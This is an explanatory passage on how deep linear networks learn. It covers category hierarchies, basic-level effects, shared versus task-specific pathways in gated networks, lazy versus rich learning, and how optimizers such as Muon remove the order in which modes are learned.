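The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how far the category's features stand out from the background. If C is 1 or less, the modes the network learns don't overlap with the category. Above 1, the overlap increases with C. This result is exact only for very large tables.

Saxe and colleagues give the example of a category of 40 objects and 40 features among 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, with an SNR of 1. The SNR is 1 when, for instance, the category's features occur in 40 percent of its objects and background features occur 10 percent of the time. C is then 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26. They say that a network can easily learn such a category, but their formula gives an overlap of only about 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the network's weights on the objects and true membership. Doubling the number of objects in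 the category raises the overlap to about 0.80. A category of 30 objects and 30 features with the same SNR has a C of 0.71 and can't be detected in any single mode, although a network with enough hidden units could still memorize the individual entries.

### When a finer distinction comes first

Research on naming seems to contradict the idea that broad categories come first. People prefer to use names like "bird" over broader ones like "animal" or narrower ones like "robin", and they learn them faster. They are also quicker to confirm that a picture shows a bird than that it shows an animal or a robin. Psychologists call this middle level the basic level.

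Saxe and colleagues reply that naming studies typically involve older children, whereas the evidence that broad distinctions come first is from children who cannot yet talk. Both findings could be true if a child first tells animals from other things and later learns the word "bird" before the word "animal". People also hear some names more often than others, which could favor the basic level. But frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because people often learn the basic level first even when experiments with artificial categories control how often each name appears.

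The tree model cannot reproduce this result because its broadest split is always stronger than the finer ones. Saxe and colleagues therefore derived the eigenvalue for any regular hierarchy of similarities. As before, it is an item's total similarity to its own category minus its total similarity to a neighboring category at the same level. If birds and fish have opposite features, their similarity is negative, so subtracting it strengthens the bird-fish distinction. The animal-plant distinction weakens because animals now have less in common. Distinctions within birds do not change.

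Comparing the formulas for two adjacent levels shows exactly when the order reverses. The bird-fish distinction is stronger than the animal-plant distinction only if birds are less similar to fish than they are to plants. This condition is demanding, and where it holds, one could ask whether the data still support "animal" as a category. Saxe and colleagues constructed similarities that meet it. This proves that a linear network can show a basic-level advantage, but leaves open whether natural categories produce one this way.

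Adding properties that distinguish the canary from the salmon can reverse the order in which the network learns about the four living things. Such a property, for example living in air as opposed to water, is +1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for both plants. Each one adds 2 to the eigenvalue of the canary-salmon mode, which starts at 1, and leaves the other modes unchanged. With one such property, the eigenvalue is 3, the same as that of the animal-plant mode. With two, it is 5, and a network that starts at 0.001 half-learns canary against salmon at about 1.7τ and animal against plant at about 2.2τ. With four, it is 9, which exceeds even the all-living-things mode's 7. The network and the learning rule are the same in every case, so whether broad categories come first depends on the data.

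Some distinctions, such as male and female, cut across the tree. Saxe and colleagues built a dataset of eight items with a hierarchy and one such distinction. Summed over items, the squared singular values are 8.84 for the four-against-four split, 4.84 for each two-against-two split and 4 for the crosscutting distinction. The network therefore learns the crosscutting distinction last, even though it involves all eight items and each two-against-two split involves only four. A second pair of sex-linked properties would double the crosscutting distinction's value to 8, and the network would then learn it before the two-against-two splits.

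A new property can also change which categories exist. In another example from Saxe and colleagues, the canary and the rose are both brightly colored. New modes replace the separate canary-salmon and oak-rose modes, and one of them separates bright things from dull ones. This groups the salmon with the oak, although the salmon's own properties haven't changed.

### Experiments with people

To compare people with networks on the same hierarchy, Rubruck and colleagues taught ten volunteers over three days which three plants grow on each of eight imaginary planets. Some plants grew on several planets and others on only one. At first people chose the most widespread plants too often, including for planets where those plants did not grow. A second group of 46 people recruited online made the same mistake.

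This looks like early learning of the average answer, but the cause is uncertain. No plant grew on every planet, so the uniform mode has no advantage over the first split in a plain linear network. Such networks did not show the human pattern, but linear networks with bias terms did. Similarities among the inputs can have the same effect, and the experiment could not separate these explanations in people. The bias toward the average answer also faded faster in one-matrix networks than in deeper ones. Rubruck and colleagues thought the one-matrix networks looked more like people, but caution that people and networks learn on different time scales. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that depth accounts for the human pattern.

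A later experiment tested a rule with exceptions instead of a hierarchy. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. Sorting by a single feature, such as wing shape, was right for six bugs and wrong for the other two. Among the 63 people who saw the bugs in a mixed order throughout, accuracy on the exceptions was 44 percent in the first block of trials, significantly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. By the third block, about 48 percent of them were following the rule alone and 25 percent the rule and its exceptions.

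Rubruck and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network on each person's exact sequence of trials, starting from small weights. All 63 networks in the mixed condition dropped below chance on the exceptions early in training because, as with the flying salmon, a broad pattern temporarily pushed their answers in the wrong direction. The experiment does not test the linear formula, because no linear network could learn these exceptions from the three features. Changing the wings from the usual good kind to the other kind would move a linear network's output in the same direction for every bug, but in this task that change turns a good bug bad in three cases out of four and a bad bug good in the fourth.

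Earlier learning also mattered. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first practiced on a different set of bugs. Those who practiced a rule about one feature later showed a larger gap between ordinary bugs and exceptions than those who practiced a rule that combined two features.

The clearest departure from "broad first" was in the first experiment, in a group that saw the exceptions early. Exceptions made up half of their first block, so the rule was right only half the time, and 1.4 percent of the group followed only the rule. As exceptions became rarer, that share rose to 36 percent by the fourth block. In the final test it was 57 percent, compared with 30 percent in the mixed group, although both groups had seen each bug equally often overall.

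## When one network learns many tasks, do shared pathways beat task-specific ones?

Shared pathways beat task-specific ones if all the tasks require the same mapping and training starts from small weights. Weights that many tasks use receive more training than weights reserved for one task, so they grow faster and remove the error before the reserved weights have learned much. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) derives this result for a deep linear network with switches that let different tasks use different parts of it.

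### Linear pathways with switches

In a gated deep linear network, every layer and every connection between layers has a gate that multiplies the activity passing through it. In the cases below, each gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and the experimenter sets it in advance for each training example. The parts that are open for a given example form an ordinary deep linear network. Because these parts can differ from one example to the next, the whole network can compute nonlinear functions.

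A standard test is exclusive-or (XOR). Each of two inputs is +1 or −1, and the output should be +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Over the four possible cases neither input correlates with the output, so the input-output correlation matrix is zero and a linear network learns nothing. Saxe and colleagues gave a gated network four pathways and opened a different one for each case. Each pathway then only has to map one input to one output, which is a linear problem. The loss they calculated for this network closely matched that of ordinary ReLU networks that also started from small weights. The match makes sense because a ReLU unit, which sets negative values to zero, behaves like a linear unit with a gate that opens when its input is positive. However, this solution involves no sharing, since each case has its own pathway.

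The gates affect training only through the correlation matrices. Each pathway has its own input-output correlation matrix, averaged over all examples, with those that close the pathway counted as zero. According to *Make Haste Slowly*, the theory of linear networks then only needs to be extended to account for how often each set of weights is used.

### The routing task

To study sharing, Saxe and colleagues used a network with M groups of input units and M groups of output units, called "domains". The domains might stand for text, images and sound. In each task, or route, the network receives an item from one input domain and produces its properties in one output domain, so there are M² routes. Each input domain has its own matrix leading into the first hidden layer, and each output domain has its own matrix leading out of the second. All routes share the matrix between the two hidden layers.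 The gates switch off every domain the current route does not use.

Training covers K output domains for each input domain, or KM routes in all. Every training example passes through the hidden matrix, but only one in M passes through any particular input or output matrix. Let b₁ be the strength of a mode in each input and output matrix, and b₂ its strength in the hidden matrix. The learned strength along a route is then b₁²b₂. For inputs of unit variance, training follows

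τ db₁/dt = (1/M) b₁b₂(s − b₁²b₂) and τ db₂/dt = b₁²(s − b₁²b₂).

Without the factor 1/M, these would be the equations for an ordinary network of three matrices. With it, Mb₁² − b₂² stays constant during training, so if both strengths start near zero, b₂ ends up about √M times as large as b₁, or about 2.65 times for seven domains. The largest changes therefore occur in the hidden matrix, which every route uses. For example, a mode with a final strength of √7, such as the all-living-things mode from earlier, would have a strength of √7 in the hidden matrix and 1 in each of the input and output matrices.

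In a simulation, Saxe and colleagues trained a network to map each of seven input domains to four output domains, using four items with seven hierarchical properties. The network then gave correct outputs on the 21 input-output routes it had never seen, because an item produced the same activity in the first hidden layer whichever domain it came from. Training on a few routes had made each input matrix map its domain to a common code and each output matrix map that code to its own domain, so any input matrix could work with any output matrix.

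### Why the shared pathway wins

The network could also have fitted its training data by learning a separate code for each input domain, since its hidden layers had 64 units each, enough for all the codes. Separate codes would have worked on the trained routes but failed on the rest.

To compare the alternatives, Saxe and colleagues divided the hidden part of the network into pathways and let P tasks use each one. With P = 1, every route has a hidden pathway to itself. With P = 4, two input domains and two output domains share a pathway, and with P = M² all of them do. If training covers every route, each hidden matrix takes part in P of the M² tasks, and each input or output matrix attached to it takes part in √P of them. The equations become

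τ db₁/dt = (√P/M²) b₁b₂(s − b₁²b₂) and τ db₂/dt = (P/M²) b₁²(s − b₁²b₂).

Every matrix learns faster as P rises, and the hidden matrix gains the most. The final ratio of b₂ to b₁ is the fourth root of P, so the ratio is 1 without sharing and √M with full sharing.

The differences in speed are large. Suppose that M = 10, s = 1, and every matrix starts with a strength of 0.1, so that each route starts at 0.001. The equations give these escape times for a mode:

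| Domains that share a hidden pathway | P | Escape time |
|---|---|---|
| one input, one output | 1 | 1,000τ |
| two inputs, two outputs | 4 | 390τ |
| five inputs, five outputs | 25 | 110τ |
| all ten inputs, all ten outputs | 100 | 42τ |

Saxe and colleagues conclude that if one network contains several kinds of pathway, the most widely shared kind will dominate. The network sums the pathways' outputs, so they all learn from the same error. By the time the fully shared pathway in this example has removed the error, a pathway dedicated to one route has grown only from 0.0010 to about 0.0011. It then stops growing because no error remains.

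The advantage of sharing shrinks when training covers fewer routes. Suppose each input domain trains with only K output domains. The fully shared pathway still escapes after about 42τ, because K does not appear in its equations. A dedicated pathway learns from one training example in KM instead of one in M², so it escapes after 400τ when K is four and after 100τ when K is one. The shared pathway's lead falls from about 24-fold when all routes are trained to less than 3-fold when K is one.

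The shared pathway would learn more even without depth because it is trained more often, but depth makes the difference much larger. Suppose a network learns four equally common tasks that use the same inputs and outputs and need the same mapping, and it has one pathway for all four and a dedicated pathway for each. If every pathway has a single matrix, the shared pathway learns 80 percent of the mapping and each dedicated pathway learns the remaining 20 percent for its own task. With starting strengths of 0.001, each dedicated pathway's share falls to about 0.6 percent with two matrices per pathway and about 0.2 percent with three.

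### Experiments with up to 10,000 tasks

Saxe and colleagues measured how many routes a network must be trained on before it performs well on the others. In the toy task with ten input and ten output domains, error on untrained routes was high when each input domain was trained with only a few output domains. It became reliably low once training covered roughly 40 percent of the routes.

They then built larger sets of tasks from two standard image datasets. For CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, they rotated the images by 40 different angles and shuffled the class labels in 40 different ways. Each combination of a rotation and a shuffle was one task, for a total of 1,600. The gated network received features from an image-recognition network that they had trained beforehand and frozen, rather than raw pixels. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 100 fixed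 shuffles of the pixels and 100 of the labels, for 10,000 tasks. On both datasets, accuracy on trained routes was high throughout, and accuracy on untrained routes caught up at about 40 percent coverage.

These networks had a single hidden layer that was open for every task and no separate dedicated pathways, so the competition was between different ways of using the same units. The MNIST network may have developed a shared code partly because 128 hidden units are too few to give each of 100 input domains its own code for ten digits. The toy and CIFAR-10 networks had enough units for separate codes, so they are better evidence that learning speed favors sharing.

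The 40 percent figure varies with the setup. When Saxe and colleagues added a mild nonlinearity to the MNIST networks with 1,600 tasks, about 25 percent was enough. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, repeated the routing task with seven domains and trained each input domain with only two output domains, or 29 percent of the routes. Networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent still generalized to all the other routes. Each output domain served two neighboring input domains, so the trained routes linked all the domains in a ring. Generalization may therefore depend on how the trained routes connect the domains as well as on how many there are.

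The same study offers strong evidence that sharing depends on unequal learning speeds. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained the network with a method that gives all the patterns in each weight update equal strength. The network fitted the trained routes perfectly but failed on the others. Its hidden matrix contained many independent patterns, whereas ordinary training had produced about four, the number the task requires. The architecture and tasks were the same, so a lack of hidden units cannot explain why only ordinary training led to sharing. In Saxe and colleagues' experiments, large initial weights also prevented generalization, although the networks learned their trained routes.

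### Competition between equal pathways

A mode can end up in a single pathway even when no pathway serves more tasks than another. In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) studied networks whose parallel pathways are all open on every example, receive the same input and sum their outputs. They asked whether the pathways would split each mode or one pathway would learn it alone.

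Both outcomes fit the data equally well, and which one the network learns depends largely on depth. All the pathways learn from the same remaining error, so any progress by one leaves less error for the others to learn from. With more than two matrices per pathway, a small lead also widens, as the growth equation given earlier implies. Suppose two pathways start at strengths of 0.0012 and 0.001 and together have to reach 1. They finish with 55 and 45 percent of the mode if each has two matrices, 79 and 21 percent if each has three, and 98 and 2 percent if each has seven.

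Shi and colleagues simulated two pathways with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, training them on eight items with 15 hierarchical properties. With two matrices per pathway, the modes divided roughly evenly between the pathways. The split was already uneven at three and four matrices, and with seven the strongest modes were mostly in one pathway or the other. Networks with ReLU or tanh nonlinearities showed the same trend.

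Which pathway learned a given mode depended on the random starting weights. In an infinitely wide network, these random differences would vanish and the pathways would split every mode equally. One pathway can also learn several modes, so the pathways won't necessarily specialize in different ones. Finding a feature in one place is weak evidence that many tasks use it, because competition between equal pathways produces the same concentration.

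The initial balance between layers can also affect whether neurons share a feature. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's output weight by a positive number and dividing its input weight by the same number does not change its contribution to the network's output. Yet *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that this rescaling alone can determine whether several neurons learn a feature together or one learns it alone. When all the neurons had the same ratio of output to input weight, they learned the feature equally. When one neuron had a large output weight relative to its input weight and the others had the reverse, that neuron learned the feature and the others' contributions shrank toward zero. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) studies a similar question in linear networks by treating two hidden neurons as competing pathways.

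### When tasks agree only in part

In the theory of the routing task, the correct mapping from items to properties is the same on every route, so sharing pathways has no drawback. The image experiments are similar. Their tasks look different because the experimenters rotate the images and shuffle the pixels or labels, but each domain has its own input or output matrix that can largely undo the change. The hidden layer can therefore recognize a digit or a photograph the same way in every task. The experiments test whether a network can find this shared solution, but not what it does when the tasks conflict.

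Saxe and colleagues worked through a small example of conflicting tasks in an appendix. The input is two random numbers, and the correct output is the first number in one context and the second number in the other. A single pathway that is open in both contexts learns the average of the two mappings, so it outputs half of each number and removes only half of the squared error. Two pathways, one for each context, solve the task exactly.

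The average also determines how well a shared pathway does in the race. Suppose ten equally common tasks use the same inputs and outputs. Nine need a mode at strength +1, and the tenth needs it at −1. The data at first push the shared pathway with the average strength, 0.8, and each dedicated pathway with only 0.1, because its task makes up a tenth of the examples. The shared pathway wins easily and moves the tenth task's output in the wrong direction, much as the animal mode made salmon appear to fly. If six tasks need +1 and four need −1, the average falls to 0.2, and the shared pathway gets only twice the push of a dedicated one. With an even split, the average is zero and the shared pathway gets no push.

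When there are many tasks, even a weak majority puts the shared pathway ahead. With 100 tasks split 60 to 40, the shared pathway gets a push of 0.2 and each dedicated pathway gets a push of 0.01. But the shared pathway only has to reach a strength of 0.2 to match the average across tasks. Dedicated weights must then supply another 0.8 for each of the 60 majority tasks and −1.2 for each of the 40 minority tasks. So the first behavior a network learns across tasks may account for little of what it finally does in each one.

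If the tasks have nothing in common, sharing a pathway doesn't make learning faster. The average of ten unrelated mappings contains each one at a tenth of its strength, which is also the strength of the learning signal on a dedicated pathway.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, obtained an exact result for partial agreement in a linear network without gates. They asked how far a network represents the difference between squares and circles in the same way for red shapes as for blue ones. Their measure, α, is the cosine of the angle between the two differences in the hidden layer. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Both the inputs and the targets contain a part of the shape difference that is the same for the two colors, and a part that reverses between them. If ν_x and ν_y are the strength of the reversing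 part divided by the strength of the common part, in the inputs and the targets respectively, training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y)).

For example, suppose the reversing part of the targets is a quarter as strong as the common part. If nothing in the inputs relates red squares to blue squares, so that ν_x = 1, then α is one third. If the reversing part is also a quarter as strong in the inputs, α is 0.6. If the inputs contain no reversing part, α is 1, even though the targets do contain one. The network can therefore use a fully shared direction for shape while producing outputs that depend partly on color.

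In these equations, small initial weights let the stronger common part grow first. The alignment can then rise above its final value and fall back as the reversing part develops. The solution assumes that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer and the data are symmetrical in shape and color. Yang and colleagues extended the theory to very wide nonlinear networks and found that, with ReLU, the alignment depends less on the targets and more on the inputs.

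### When the network has to learn the gates

In the race theory, the experimenter sets the gates that determine which tasks may use which weights. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) used gradient descent to adjust the gates as well as the weights. The network had several weight matrices, each with its own gate, and summed their gated outputs. Two tasks alternated in blocks, and the network received no signal of which task was current or when it changed. The tasks had nothing to share because their input-output mappings were random and gave responses at right angles to each other.

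In the early blocks, both matrices changed to fit the current task. Later, each matrix specialized in one task, and the network adapted to a switch by changing its gates. The two processes reinforced each other, because specialized weights made the gates move faster and well-separated gates protected the unused weights from change. Specialization required long enough blocks, gates that learned faster than the weights, and penalties that discouraged negative gates and kept their total near 1. Without the difference in speed and the penalties, both matrices kept relearning each task.

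The result fits the calculation for unrelated tasks, in which a shared pathway has no advantage. The network could still reuse the pathways it had learned. After training on three tasks, it quickly learned new tasks that were sums of two old ones, by opening two gates together. Sandbrink and colleagues also tried pairs of clothing-recognition tasks with different amounts of common structure. The network switched between tasks about equally fast in each case, but switching speed does not show whether the tasks shared weights.

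In a larger experiment, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (*Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, 2025) found that consistent pathways may not form by default. They trained 20 networks on 82 short tasks of the kind psychologists use to study decisions. Each network had three layers, and each layer contained a small subnetwork, or "expert", a larger one, and a connection that skipped both. A trainable router set how much each of these contributed. They then compared how heavily each task relied on the larger experts. The average correlation between networks was 0.03, so the tasks did not determine the routes.

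The routes also did not work on their own. When Cook and colleagues switched off experts that contributed no more than 2.5 percent of a layer's output, accuracy fell from 98 percent to about 16 percent. Consistent pathways appeared after they penalized the use of larger experts and reduced that penalty for tasks the network had not yet mastered. Together these changes raised the correlation to 0.71. Randomly disabling little-used experts during training made the pathways much less dependent on the rest of the network, but lowered overall accuracy and reduced the correlation to 0.51.

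This evidence concerns whether routes are predictable and does not directly test whether shared pathways learn faster. Two networks could each share an expert among many tasks and still use different experts. Cook and colleagues note that routers in such systems tend to rely on whichever expert learned fastest, which resembles the race. But there, an expert that learns faster early on can be given more tasks, so its wide use may be a result of fast learning as well as a cause.

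Some recent methods build sharing into the design. *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) describes a deep nonlinear network that uses the same weight matrices for all tasks. It infers the gates again in each round of training, without being told whether the task has changed, so an experimenter doesn't have to set them. Because the weights are shared from the start, the method cannot show that sharing would emerge by itself.

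Dragutinović and colleagues give a small example in which sharing emerged without gates set by the experimenter. They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in equal steps. The training sequences included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forward and of 1 and 3 backward, but not 2 backward. After training with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the network continued sequences with the missing step nearly as well as those with a step of 2 forward. It relied mainly on one of the two attention heads in a layer, the units that combine information from different positions in the sequence. All the steps follow one arithmetic rule, so sharing helps in this task too and has no drawback.

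## Does the order survive large initial weights and other optimizers?

Large random initial weights usually remove the order, as do optimizers that give every pattern in a weight update the same strength. A deep linear network then learns strong and weak modes at nearly the same speed and no longer favors pathways that many tasks share. The training error doesn't show this change, because the network can fit its training data either way.

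### Rich and lazy learning

A network with one input, one output and many hidden units is enough to show the difference. Let c be the list of weights into the hidden units and d the list of weights out of them. The learned strength a is the sum of the products of matching weights, and it follows

τ da/dt = G(s − a), where G = |c|² + |d|².

Here |c|² is the sum of the squared weights in c, and likewise for d. G sets how fast the network removes whatever error remains. The update rules keep G² − 4a² constant, so if a starts at zero and G starts at G₀, then

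G = √(G₀² + 4a²).

When G₀ is much smaller than s, G grows along with a. Learning starts slowly and accelerates, which gives the S-shaped curve. This is the rich regime, in which the hidden layer changes to fit the task. When G₀ is much larger than 2s, G barely changes and the curve becomes an exponential:

a(t) = s(1 − e^(−G₀t/τ)).

With large initial weights, the network is in the lazy regime, in which the hidden layer barely changes during training. Every mode is half learned after 0.69τ/G₀, whatever its singular value, so the modes are not learned in stages.

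Suppose the network has 10,000 hidden units and every weight is +0.03 or −0.03 at random. The squares of the weights add up to G₀ = 18, while the products mostly cancel, leaving a typical starting strength of 0.09, positive or negative. To reach a target of 1, the weights need to change by about 5 percent, and G rises from 18 to 18.1. If the weights are a hundred times smaller, G starts at 0.0018 and has to reach about 2, so the two lists of weights must grow more than thirtyfold.

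The transition between the regimes is gradual. The table shows when the strongest and weakest modes of the four living things are half learned, assuming each mode has its own hidden directions. Every mode starts at 0.001 in the top row, which is the earlier example, and at zero in the other rows.

| G₀ | All living things | Canary against salmon | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.5τ | 3.5τ | 2.3 |
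| 0.1 | 0.88τ | 1.8τ | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.28τ | 0.33τ | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.068τ | 0.069τ | 1.01 |

### The tangent kernel

In a network with many inputs and outputs, a table of numbers called the neural tangent kernel takes the place of G. For each pair of examples, it measures how much a small training step on one would change the network's output for the other. In a two-matrix linear network, the kernel has two parts. One depends on how similar the two examples are in the hidden layer, because a step on W₂ affects examples with similar hidden activity. The other depends on how similar the inputs are and on the size of the output weights, because a step on W₁ acts through both.

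The kernel changes as the hidden layer develops in the rich regime, but stays close to its initial value in the lazy regime. Lazy training is therefore a linear process that one could predict before it starts.

A fixed kernel can still produce an order, because the network removes error faster along patterns with larger kernel eigenvalues. In a network with one matrix, the kernel depends only on the inputs, so input statistics set the order. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analyze such a network on classes of unequal size. The network learns the pattern for each class at a rate proportional to q, the average squared input along that pattern. In their example, three classes make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the data, and their q values are 0.625, 0.425 and 0.325. At a learning rate of 0.01, the patterns are half learned after about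 111, 163 and 213 steps.

A lazy network can therefore learn common inputs before rare ones, but it does not learn a pattern sooner just because many properties go with it. The four living things appear equally often and have unrelated inputs, so a very wide network with large random weights learns all four modes at the same pace.

### Exact solutions from large weights

Large weights do not always produce lazy learning. In *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2022), Braun, Dominé and colleagues found an exact solution for how two-matrix networks learn from any "zero-balanced" initial weights, which satisfy W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the network with one input and one output, zero-balanced means that the lists c and d are identical or negatives of each other, so the solution does not cover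 the example with 10,000 hidden units and random weights.

If the lists are identical, G equals 2a throughout training, however large the weights are. When the weights start large, the learned strength starts above its target and falls toward it, and near the end the gap closes at a rate of 2s/τ. If every mode of the four living things starts far above its target, the plateaus disappear, but the strong mode still settles first. The all-living-things mode comes within 1 percent of its target after 0.87τ, and the canary-salmon mode does so after 2.3τ.

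Zero-balanced weights also lead to the same hidden layer whatever their size, because training preserves the balance and each mode therefore ends with strength √s in both layers. Braun and colleagues confirmed this by training three networks on a hierarchy of living things, starting from small random weights, large random weights and large zero-balanced weights. All three learned the same input-output map. Both networks with large weights learned quickly and without stages, but only the one with large random weights failed to represent the hierarchy in its hidden layer. So a learning curve without stages doesn't prove that the hidden layer stayed as it was.

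*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends the solution to layers of unequal strength, where W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ equals λ times the identity matrix. When λ is far from zero in either direction, every mode has reached nearly the same fraction of its target at time t, 1 − e^(−|λ|t/τ). The layer with small weights takes on the structure of the task, so the sign of λ determines which layer adapts.

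This affects what the network does with new facts. In the earlier test, a trained network learns a new property of oaks. Dominé and colleagues' formulas for the trained hidden layer give the following predictions for the other items, scaled so that the prediction for the oak is 1.

| Balance between layers | Rose | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (λ = 0) | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| First layer stronger (λ = −10) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
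| Second layer stronger (λ = 10) | 0.65 | 0.32 |

When the first layer is stronger, the network applies the new fact almost only to oaks. When the second layer is stronger, it extends the fact to each item roughly in proportion to the number of properties that item shares with the oak, which is two of three for the rose and one of three for the canary. The network learned all four modes at nearly the same speed in both cases, so losing the order does not by itself prevent a network from generalizing along the hierarchy.

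The network's shape also matters. If the network narrows or widens from input to output, some values of λ produce a lazy phase followed by a rich one, because the initial hidden layer cannot express the solution. Dominé and colleagues caution that their lazy result for unequally scaled layers need not hold in nonlinear networks, where large output weights can speed up rich learning.

Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks* (2023), studied networks whose first-layer weights start at an adjustable scale and whose second-layer weights start at zero. The network converges to the same linear function at every initial scale, so its predictions on new inputs are the same and only the hidden layer differs. For a mode with a target of 1, a small start gives the first layer a strength of about 1 along that mode and almost zero along unused directions.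 With a large start, where their scale parameter is 10, the strength is 4.478 along the mode and 4.472 along unused directions, so the mode hardly stands out. Varre and colleagues add that random noise during training can leave a few strong directions in the hidden layer even after a large start.

### Why large weights prevent sharing

The structure of the hidden layer affects predictions when a network must combine parts that were not trained together, as in the routing task, where all routes share one hidden matrix. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on this task from a range of initial weight sizes, and every network reached zero error on its trained routes. Networks that started with small weights learned in stages, used nearly the same hidden code for an item whichever domain it came from, and generalized to untrained routes. Networks that started with large weights learned quickly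 and smoothly, but they kept a separate random code for each domain and failed on untrained routes. In experiments with image tasks, networks also reached low error on trained routes at every initial size but generalized only when the initial weights were small.

The tangent kernel explains this failure. Suppose a training step on the route from text to sound changes the hidden matrix. This change affects the route from images to video only to the extent that the two input matrices produce similar hidden activity and the two output matrices read from similar hidden directions. Large random matrices have little overlap, and training hardly changes them in the lazy regime, so the step has almost no effect on the other route even though both routes use the same hidden matrix.

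If a network's initial weights are large and unrelated, it may learn each task separately even when every task uses some of the same weights. This limits the argument that a network trained on many tasks will build a common pathway.

### Muon learns all modes together

The optimizer can remove the order even when the initial weights are small. Muon is a recent optimizer that developers have used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. Before applying the update for each weight matrix, it splits the update into patterns by an approximate SVD and sets all their strengths to 1. Theorists study a simpler version, spectral gradient descent, which uses an exact SVD and no momentum, so it does not carry over part of earlier updates.

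Under ordinary gradient descent, the update to the first layer along a mode is d(s − cd), which is tiny when d is tiny. Spectral gradient descent replaces this number with 1 as long as any error remains along the mode, and does the same in the second layer. If both strengths start near zero, they grow in proportion to time, and the mode follows

a = (t/τ)² until it reaches s.

A mode therefore takes τ√s to learn, as Dragutinović and colleagues show when they restate Vasudeva and colleagues' result. All modes grow together, and the weakest finish first because they have the least to grow. For the four living things, the two finest contrasts finish at 1.0τ, animal against plant at 1.3τ, and the mode shared by all four at 1.6τ. At 1.0τ the network can fully distinguish a canary from a salmon, but its prediction that either grows is only 0.38.

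Spectral descent also removes the false prediction that salmon fly. Under gradient descent, this error arose because the modes that raise the prediction grew before the mode that lowers it. Under spectral descent, the mode that lowers it is ahead, so the prediction falls to −0.26 before returning to zero.

Under spectral descent, adding layers brings the modes' finishing times closer together, the opposite of its effect before. With three matrices the times become 1.0τ, 1.2τ and 1.4τ, and Vasudeva and colleagues found the same effect of depth in their general solution. The training path also avoids the saddles, because spectral descent takes a full-sized step however small the gradient is. But this means that any small error left after the network has learned a mode also produces a full-sized step, and Dragutinović and colleagues observed persistent oscillations around the target, which momentum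 did not remove.

In the three-class example with one matrix, spectral descent finishes learning the patterns for the common, middle and rare classes after about 80, 71 and 62 steps, so it removes the effect of frequency as well as depth. When Vasudeva and colleagues simulated Muon itself, with momentum, it also learned the patterns at similar rates.

Rescaling the updates also removes the advantage that a shared pathway gets from serving many tasks. According to Dragutinović and colleagues, which pathway learns fastest then depends on other factors, such as the random initial weights. This explains why their network failed on untrained routes when they switched to spectral descent.

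Simplified linear attention layers behave similarly. Dragutinović and colleagues calculated that gradient descent from small weights trains the attention heads one at a time, while spectral descent trains all of them together. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed only two, gradient descent activated two heads and Muon activated all 20.

### When equal speeds help and when they hurt

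Researchers disagree about whether losing the order is a drawback. Vasudeva and colleagues present it as an advantage on unbalanced data. In one experiment, each handwritten digit appeared in its usual color 99 percent of the time. Muon and two comparison methods were all nearly perfect on digits in their usual colors, but Muon's accuracy on digits in the wrong color improved much sooner. They also trained image classifiers on data in which common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones. All the methods were similarly accurate on the common classes, but Muon was more accurate on the rare ones, especially early in training.

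Dragutinović and colleagues found a case where Muon did worse. Every training image of a handwritten digit also contained a single bright pixel whose position identified the digit. The network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for longer than the one trained with Muon. When they later moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the gradient descent network usually followed the shape, while the Muon network usually followed the pixel. With a brighter pixel, the Muon network relied on the pixel less than the gradient descent network did.

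The two sets of results are compatible because gradient descent first learns whichever pattern is strongest. In the colored digits, that was the misleading color. In the other experiment, it was the digit's shape, until the pixel became bright enough to overtake it. An optimizer that learns both patterns at once therefore does better than gradient descent on the colored digits and worse in the other experiment.

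In the transformer experiment on number sequences, the model trained with Muon again did not learn the shared structure. Unlike the model trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, it did not generalize to the held-out step of 2 backward, and it used both attention heads about equally. Dragutinović and colleagues found the same result when they held out steps of 1 backward instead, and when they used three or four heads per layer.

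Introducing the steps gradually, on four schedules, did not restore sharing with Muon, and neither did penalizing large weights. Gradually switching on the weights, head by head, did help with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, although success varied greatly with the learning rate. This is some evidence that learning everything at once prevented sharing.

But gradient descent also failed on the missing step when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalization (which rescales a layer's activity), or added feed-forward layers. All three are standard in language models. Smaller attention heads had the same effect. The experiment shows that the choice of optimizer can determine whether a transformer shares structure, but it is weak evidence that gradient descent would make a language model do so.

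### What Adam does to the order

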